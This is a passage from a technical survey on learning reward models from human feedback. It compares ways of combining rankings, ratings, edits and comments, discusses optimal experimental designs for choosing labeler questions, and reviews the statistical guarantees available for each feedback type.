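If a user retries and then copies the second answer, that can serve as a comparison between the two answers. Suppose answer A satisfies people 80% of the time and answer B 50% of the time. Users copy an answer when satisfied and retry when dissatisfied. If B comes first, the chance that the user retries and then copies A is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If A comes first, the chance that they retry and then copy B is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If both orders are equally common, A wins four out of five of these comparisons, as Bradley-Terry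 predicts when each answer's reward is the log-odds that it satisfies the user. The calculation fails when people retry for other reasons, such as wanting more ideas for a birthday message.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

If each type of feedback has a probability model, a developer can use them together. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the replies, given the same rewards. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

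$$\log P(\text{all replies}\mid r)=\sum_i \log P_i(c_i\mid r,\eta_i)$$

A ranking adds its Plackett-Luce log-probability to the log-likelihood, and an edit adds the log-probability of choosing the edited text over the draft. Each type of feedback has its own η. Summing these terms assumes that pieces of feedback are independent given the rewards, but one person's edits and rankings may share a bias.

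A wrong value of η for one type of feedback can distort the reward estimate from all types combined. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's. In 100 careful comparisons with η = 1, people choose A 73 times. In 100 hurried edits with η = 0.25, their changes favour A only 56 times. The table shows the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward gap from both datasets combined.

| Assumed η for the edits | Estimated reward gap |
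|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 (correct) | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.08 |

If the developer assumes the edits are very reliable, their nearly even split seems to show that the answers are almost equally good, and this outweighs the careful comparisons. Assuming the edits are noisier than they are does much less harm, because the estimate then relies mostly on the comparisons. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) also found, in simulations and a user study, that overestimating people's consistency can severely damage reward learning. Estimating η from data for each type of feedback worked better than using a default value.

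*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes two alternatives to combining the probabilities directly. Developers can convert one type of feedback into another, such as demonstrations into preferences, or use each type for a separate purpose, such as one for the main goal and one for safety limits.

*MAVRL* (2026) uses a separate probability model for each type of feedback, so developers don't have to choose weights for several losses by hand. Those weights can be hard to choose, and a poor choice may explain why adding the two losses in Misra and colleagues' editing experiment helped with summaries but not emails. Combining feedback types helped MAVRL recover rewards more accurately and made the trained policies more robust on a range of reinforcement learning tests.

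### Do mixtures beat rankings for the same effort?

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six types of feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*: ratings, pairwise comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, ratings of typical situations, and comparisons between those situations. They trained programs to control simulated robots and vehicles in ten environments. They used software to generate all the feedback from the true rewards or from expert policies, and the experiments included no language models.

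Other types of feedback matched or beat pairwise comparisons across the environments. Ratings and comparisons of typical situations generally worked best and held up well when the researchers added noise. But the simulation produced this feedback by grouping similar moments and averaging their true reward, information a person might struggle to provide.

Metz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of the six reward models. The combination did as well as the best single type in HalfCheetah, a running task, but no better than the average single type in Walker2d, a walking task. Each reward model had learned from 10,000 pieces of feedback, so the combination used six times as much feedback as any one type. The results therefore give little reason to expect mixing types to help if the total amount of feedback stayed the same. Equal amounts of feedback also wouldn't take equal effort, because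 a demonstration usually takes a person longer than a comparison.

For language models, CH-Wang and colleagues provide the closest comparison by labeler time. Labelers took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds, or 9% longer, when they also marked passages and gave reasons. The marks led to a better model than the choices alone, so the extra 36 seconds appear worthwhile.

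The marks might not have the same advantage over rankings. If labeler time grew in proportion to the number of answers, ranking four would take about 840 seconds. At 3.8 comparisons per ranking, ranking would then provide nearly twice as much information per minute as choosing between two, though slow decisions would reduce the advantage. A fair test would also let the model revise the ranked answers without marks; otherwise, only the marked answers would benefit from revision.

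## Which results about rankings carry over to other feedback?

The method for choosing which questions to ask labelers carries over to most feedback that has a probability model, but accuracy guarantees usually need a new proof for each format. Thekumparampil and colleagues designed their algorithm only for K-way rankings and list this as a limitation. Mukherjee and colleagues, who studied both ratings and rankings, argue more broadly in their conclusion that an optimal design exists whenever learning from people means maximizing a likelihood, and that developers could use it exactly as the paper does. They don't prove this, and developers can't always use the design without changes.

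An optimal design divides a fixed number of questions among the available lists of answers so that the replies give the most precise estimate of the rewards.

### How the method works

Both papers describe each answer by d features, which are numbers calculated from the text of the prompt and the answer. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights θ. To estimate the weights, a developer takes four steps:

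1. Write down the likelihood, which is the probability of each possible reply given θ.
2. Work out how much information a reply about each list would give. With several weights, this Fisher information is a matrix with d rows and d columns, because a reply can reveal more about some combinations of weights than others. Both papers approximate it by AᵢAᵢᵀ, where the columns of Aᵢ describe list i.
3. Find the share of questions, π(i), that each list should receive.
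4. Draw lists at random according to these shares, collect the replies and fit θ by maximum likelihood.

The third step solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\log\det V_\pi,\qquad V_\pi=\sum_i \pi(i)\,A_iA_i^{\top}$$

After many replies, the plausible values of θ form an ellipsoid whose volume shrinks as the determinant of V grows. If a plan leaves some combination of weights untested, the determinant is zero. The plan doesn't depend on the replies, so a developer can calculate it before hiring anyone.

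The plan for ratings differs from the plan for rankings only in the columns of Aᵢ. Each column for ratings contains one answer's features, because a rating depends on one answer's reward. Rankings depend only on gaps between rewards, so their columns contain differences between two answers' features. For a list of four answers, Aᵢ has four columns for ratings and six for rankings.

Choosing lists at random can be very wasteful. In an example from Mukherjee and colleagues, only one of 1,000 lists contains an answer with a certain feature. Random sampling would show labelers that list about once in 1,000 questions, while the optimal design for ratings would use it for half of all questions.

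Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that the plan with the largest determinant minimizes the highest uncertainty about any list, measured by the score tr(AᵢᵀV⁻¹Aᵢ). Under this plan, no list scores above d, and every list that receives questions scores exactly d, so a developer can check a plan against this rule. The best plan never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 lists, which is 666 for 36 features, even if there are millions to choose from.

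### Three lists and two designs

A small example shows how much the format can change the plan. Each list below has two answers, and each answer has two features.

| List | First answer | Second answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| C | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |

Let a, b and c be the shares of questions about lists A, B and C. For rankings, the determinant is ab, which is largest when half the questions are about A and half about B. List C gets no questions because its two answers have the same features, so under the model, labelers choose between them at random.

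For ratings, the determinant is a² + 36ac + ab + 18bc. It is largest when a is 18/35 and c is 17/35, so A gets 51% of the questions, C gets 49% and B gets none. The answers in C have large features, so rating them gives a precise estimate of the sum of the two weights. The scores confirm both plans. With the ranking plan, A and B score 2 and C scores 0. With the rating plan, A and C score 2 and B scores 1.

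A developer who used the rating plan to collect rankings would waste almost half the questions, because the replies to them would be random. The rest would reveal only the difference between the two weights, so no number of replies could show how far apart the answers in B are. Using the ranking plan to collect ratings would work, but the determinant would fall from 9.26 to 0.50, so estimating the two weights with the same overall precision would take about 4.3 times as many questions.

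However, policy training depends on accurate gaps between answers to the same prompt, and the rating plan is not the best way to estimate them. The table shows the standard errors after 100 rating questions if the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1.

| Plan for collecting ratings | Error in the gap for A | Error in the gap for B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating plan: 51% A, 49% C | 0.20 | 0.10 |
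| Ranking plan: 50% A, 50% B | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The rating plan gives the least precise estimate of A's gap because it is also designed to measure the overall level of the rewards in C, which policy training doesn't need. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that their designs may not be optimal for ranking. So a developer who changes the feedback format has to consider both what each reply reveals and which estimates need to be accurate.

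### Searching trillions of lists

Mukherjee and colleagues start with fixed lists of K answers. Thekumparampil and colleagues allow any K of N answers to form a list, so 100 answers give about 17 trillion possible lists of ten.

Their algorithm builds on the Frank-Wolfe method, which starts with any workable plan, finds the list with the highest score, moves some of the questions to that list and repeats. Because nobody can score 17 trillion lists at every step, the algorithm scores a random sample, up to 100,000 lists in the largest tests. It also saves time by calculating one number for each of the 4,950 pairs of answers, then scoring each list of ten by adding the numbers for its 45 pairs.

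Thekumparampil and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges, but their bound on the number of steps grows with the number of lists divided by the sample size. For lists of ten, that ratio is about 170 million. The bound is pessimistic because the proof counts progress only in steps where the sample includes the best list. In practice, the algorithm typically converged in about 100 steps. For 161,700 lists of three, this took less than three minutes.

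The convergence proof doesn't require the columns of Aᵢ to be differences, so it also covers other feedback formats. With ratings, the random search is unnecessary because a list's score is the sum of a separate score for each answer. The best list of ten is therefore the ten answers with the highest scores. A developer would need to calculate 100 scores at each step instead of sampling from trillions of lists.

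### How much do the designs save?

Both papers compare their designs with choosing lists at random and with methods that group similar lists. Mukherjee and colleagues also test APO, an earlier algorithm for choosing pairs. The Anthropic dataset has two answers per question, Nectar has seven, and the search datasets TREC-DL and BEIR-COVID have 100 candidate answers.

| Test | K | Where the replies came from | Result |
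|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, artificial data, ratings | 4 | Simulation | Errors fell fastest, but three other methods were close |
| The same data, rankings | 4 | Simulation | 60 questions did as well as 100 with the best alternatives |
| Nectar | 5 | Simulation, with weights fitted to the dataset | 150 did as well as 500 |
| Anthropic | 2 | Simulation, with weights fitted to the dataset | 300 did as well as 1,000 |
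| Thekumparampil and colleagues, Nectar, TREC-DL and BEIR-COVID | 2 and 3 | Simulation, with random weights | Fewest ordering errors |
| TREC-DL and BEIR-COVID | Varied | Orders already in the datasets | Fewer errors than random lists |

These are large savings, but neither team collected new replies from people. The simulated labelers followed the same model that the designs assume, and the existing rankings contained no random variation between replies. The tests therefore show what a design can save when the feedback model is right. Only one test used ratings, and its data were artificial and the design's advantage was small.

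Neither paper trained a language model on the replies. Both used a fixed set of features for each answer, whereas developers usually train the whole network when they fit a reward model. Both list work with language models as a next step.

### When does an optimal design exist?

The first part of the general claim is mostly right. If a feedback model has a likelihood, a developer can usually calculate each question's information matrix for any assumed θ. If the questions together identify every weight, some plan maximizes the determinant of the total information matrix. Finding that plan is a concave maximization problem, so it has no local maxima that fall short of the global one, even when the likelihood has several.

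Some feedback formats can share a plan. Like a rating, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down depends on one answer's reward. The information it provides varies with that reward, but if rewards are bounded, a developer can replace the varying amount with its minimum. Each list's information is then the same constant multiple of its information under ratings, so the best plan is the same. Comparisons with ties or grades can also use the plan for ordinary comparisons if the developer knows the thresholds.

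Asking labelers for only the best answer leads to the same plan as asking for a full ranking, even though a full ranking gives much more information. In their proof for rankings, Mukherjee and colleagues put a lower bound on the information by keeping only the first of the K − 1 choices that make up a ranking. That first choice is the best answer, so this part of the proof also covers labelers who name only the best answer.

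### Information that depends on the rewards

Replacing the true information with a minimum can produce a poor plan. Under Bradley-Terry, a comparison gives less information as the reward gap between the answers widens, and the developer doesn't know the gaps before collecting replies. Suppose there is one feature, and the answers differ on it by 1 in one list and by 2 in another. The simplified method always chooses the second list. But if the feature's true weight is 3, the reward gaps are 3 and 6, and the first list gives 4.6 times as much information because labelers almost never disagree about the second.

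Mukherjee and colleagues avoid such extreme cases by assuming that no reward gap exceeds 2. For pairs, P(1 − P) then stays between 0.105 and 0.25. In the example, the weight could be at most 1, and the second list would be the right choice.

They also tested a two-stage alternative on pairs. They asked some questions with the simplified plan, estimated the rewards, and used the estimates to plan the remaining questions. The table shows the errors after 500 questions, averaged over 100 runs. The ranking loss counts pairs in the wrong order.

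| Plan | Prediction error | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified plan throughout | 15.8 | 0.107 |
| New plan after 100 questions | 100.4 | 0.142 |
| New plan after 200 questions | 65.8 | 0.114 |
| New plan after 300 questions | 30.5 | 0.103 |
| New plan after 400 questions | 19.8 | 0.104 |
| True rewards known in advance | 9.2 | 0.092 |

Knowing the true rewards would have reduced the prediction error by about 40%, but switching to estimated rewards increased it. The early estimates are probably so poor that the new plan leaves out questions that wrongly appear settled. Switching after 300 or 400 questions gave a slightly lower ranking loss than the simplified plan, but the differences were close to the margin of error. The simplified plan therefore seems a reasonable choice for pairs. Formats whose information varies more with the rewards would need their own tests.

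### Why accuracy guarantees need new proofs

A plan determines which questions to ask, but a guarantee also has to cover how the developer estimates the rewards from the replies. For ratings, Mukherjee and colleagues use ordinary least squares. They prove that the chance of putting two answers in the wrong order is at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta^2 n}{8d}\right)$$

where Δ is the gap between the two rewards and n is the number of questions. With 36 features and a gap of 1, about 1,060 questions bring this limit down to 5%. For rankings, they use maximum likelihood and rely on an error bound from Zhu and colleagues. The resulting limit contains an unknown constant and a factor of K⁴, so it doesn't give a number of questions. Thumbs ratings can reuse the plan for numerical ratings, but the least-squares proof doesn't cover their estimator.

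Both estimators benefit from a concave log-likelihood, which has no false peaks where a search could get stuck. Some realistic feedback models don't have a concave log-likelihood. For example, Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance of a random reply, which makes the probability of a preference 0.05 + 0.9σ(d), where d is the reward gap.

Suppose there is one feature, and labelers prefer the answer with 1 more unit of it in four comparisons but reject an answer with 10 more units in a fifth. With the allowance for random replies, the likelihood has a peak at a weight of about −0.15, but it is higher at large positive weights, where the fifth reply is treated as a mistake. A search that starts at zero would move in the wrong direction and stop at that peak. An optimal design can choose informative questions for this model, but it can't ensure that the search finds the best estimate.

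### Edits and comments

Even if a developer treats an edit as a pairwise comparison with the draft, they can't calculate the difference between the two texts' features until the person has written the edit. To plan the questions, the developer would have to predict the likely edits and average over them, which neither paper does.

Written comments have no agreed probability model, so the method can only use them after the developer has turned them into scores or pairs.

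### Mixed populations

When labelers want different things, a likelihood can exist even though no experimental design yields information about its parameters. In the earlier example, two opposed groups had feature weights of w and −w, and every pairwise comparison split evenly whatever w was. The Fisher information about w is therefore zero for every pair, so no method of choosing pairs can help estimate w.

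Picking the best of three answers did reveal something about w. When the feature values are 1, 0 and −1 and w is 1, each reply gives 0.107 units of information, so 100 replies would estimate w with a standard error of about 0.31. In this case, changing the format matters more than choosing better questions.

Unknown labeler consistency causes a similar problem. If the developer doubles the assumed consistency and halves every reward, the probabilities of all comparisons stay the same, so the determinant is zero for every plan until the developer fixes one of the two scales.

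### Designs that favour near-copies

An optimal design can also select lists for which its feedback model is wrong. Suppose labelers rank three answers that differ in one feature, which runs from 0 to 1. The ranking design favors lists with large squared differences between pairs. These squared differences total 1.5 for a list with values of 0, 0.5 and 1, but 2 for a list with values of 0, 1 and 1. The design therefore selects the second list, in which two answers are alike.

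In the example from Xu and colleagues, lists with two similar answers led to the wrong rewards. The experiments in the two optimal-design papers could not have revealed this problem, because their simulated labelers followed Plackett-Luce and the order of answers in their existing rankings never depended on what else was in the list. With more features, a design also has to cover other differences between answers, so it may be less likely to choose near-copies. A developer could exclude lists with very similar answers before calculating the plan.

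### Guarantees for other kinds of noise

Some results need much weaker assumptions than the Plackett-Luce model. The guarantees from Alovisetti and colleagues hold when the noise in labelers' judgments has a log-concave distribution, a class that includes the normal distribution and the Gumbel distribution behind Plackett-Luce. Their algorithms don't require specifying the distribution, only an upper limit, V, on its variance.

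With full rankings, the algorithm counts how often each item ranks above each other item. The proof shows that if one item's reward is higher by ε, it must rank above the other with a probability of at least

$$\frac12+\frac12\min\!\left\{\frac23,\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{6V}}\right\}$$

If the noise variance is at most 1.64, as in Plackett-Luce, an item with a lead of 0.5 must win at least 58% of comparisons. It wins 62% with Gumbel noise and 61% with normal noise. The algorithm collects rankings until it can reliably detect leads of this size.

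Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of rankings it needs in the worst case grows with V/ε². Detecting gaps half as large takes about four times as many rankings. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate for small gaps. If labelers name only the best item, the corresponding number is V/(P_min ε²), where P_min is the chance that the least popular item wins.

These guarantees cover only the order of the items. A win rate of 62% shows which item is better under any of these noise distributions, but turning it into a reward gap requires knowing the distribution. Results about order therefore carry over between feedback models more easily than results about reward gaps.

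The way researchers measure errors also affects which results carry over. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* gives a guarantee for best-only replies that doesn't depend on P_min, but the guarantee uses gaps between weights e^r instead of gaps between rewards r. Rewards of −4 and −5 correspond to weights of 0.018 and 0.007, so swapping these two poor answers counts as a small error even though their rewards differ by 1. A developer who wants to separate bad answers from dangerous ones can't rely on this guarantee.

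Alovisetti and colleagues assume that people always judge the same set of items and that errors are independent. Their results therefore don't cover near-identical items that appeal to the same people, or a reward model that must score new answers. They leave top-m rankings, other noise distributions and the choice of which items to show for future work.

### When rewards change over time

Some guarantees for numerical feedback fail for rankings. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several actions whose rewards can change in any way. For example, a service might choose which language model should answer each request. The goal is for the algorithm's average shortfall from the best single action in hindsight to shrink towards zero. Standard algorithms achieve this when they receive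 numerical rewards.

Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always do so from rankings of the current rewards. They model rankings with Plackett-Luce and divide the rewards by a temperature τ, so a lower τ means more consistent rankings. The proof covers every τ up to 0.1 and needs only two actions.

We can see why with two language models and τ = 0.1. Suppose model 1 is better by 1 on a random 43% of requests and worse by 0.2 on the rest. Users then rank it first half the time, although it is better by 0.32 on average. If the models swap roles, users still rank model 1 first half the time. The service can't tell the two cases apart from the rankings, so whatever it does, it loses an average of at least 0.16 per request in one of them. With unbiased ratings, it would soon learn which model was better.

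Rankings are enough if the rewards change slowly. Liu and colleagues split recent rankings into pairs and estimate the current rewards from how often each action wins. A longer window of past rankings reduces noise but includes more outdated ones. The average shortfall shrinks to zero if the total change in the rewards grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

The guarantee also holds if people rank actions by their average reward so far, because one new round has little effect on a long average. If people evaluate every action in each round and τ is fixed, the rewards can change in any way. But the guarantee fails if the rankings are almost free of noise, because the win rates no longer show how large the gaps between the averages are. If people evaluate only the actions the service shows them, the proof again requires the rewards to change slowly.

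Liu and colleagues tested one of their algorithms by having it choose among four language models for prompts from a public dataset. The average shortfall shrank over time. The rankings were based on a reward model's scores, so the test doesn't show whether people would rank the way the proofs assume.

### Results by type of feedback

The table lists the conditions for each type of feedback. DPO can use a feedback model directly if the unknown term Z(x) cancels. The concavity column assumes that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features and that any thresholds are known. With any of these models, training a whole network can create local maxima that are not global.

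"Large-sample theory" means the general result that maximum likelihood estimates approach the true rewards as data grow, if the model is correct and the questions can identify those rewards. It doesn't establish how many replies a developer needs.

| Feedback | Probability model | Does Z(x) cancel? | Is the log-likelihood concave? | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Plackett-Luce | Yes | Yes | Error bounds for optimal designs from Mukherjee and colleagues; bounds on the number of rankings from Alovisetti and colleagues |
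| Best answer only | First Plackett-Luce choice | Yes | Yes | Bounds on the number of replies from Alovisetti and colleagues |
| Numerical ratings | Reward plus normal noise | Only in differences between ratings | Yes | Error bounds for optimal designs from Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Thumbs or rating categories | Thresholds on the reward | No | Yes | Large-sample theory |
| Comparisons with ties or grades | Thresholds on the reward gap | Yes | Yes | Large-sample theory |
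| Comparisons with some random replies | Bradley-Terry plus a fixed error rate | Yes | No | Large-sample theory, if the search finds the highest peak |
| Edits treated as pairs | Bradley-Terry for the draft and the edited text | Yes | Yes | Large-sample theory, but no optimal design without predicting the edits |
| Choices that include near-copies | Nested logit | Yes | Yes, if the developer fixes λ | Large-sample theory, if the groups are right |
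| Rankings from people with different tastes | Mixture of Plackett-Luce models | Yes, within each group | No | Rankings of four answers can identify two groups |
| Written comments | No agreed model | Depends on the conversion | Depends on the conversion | None for the comments themselves |
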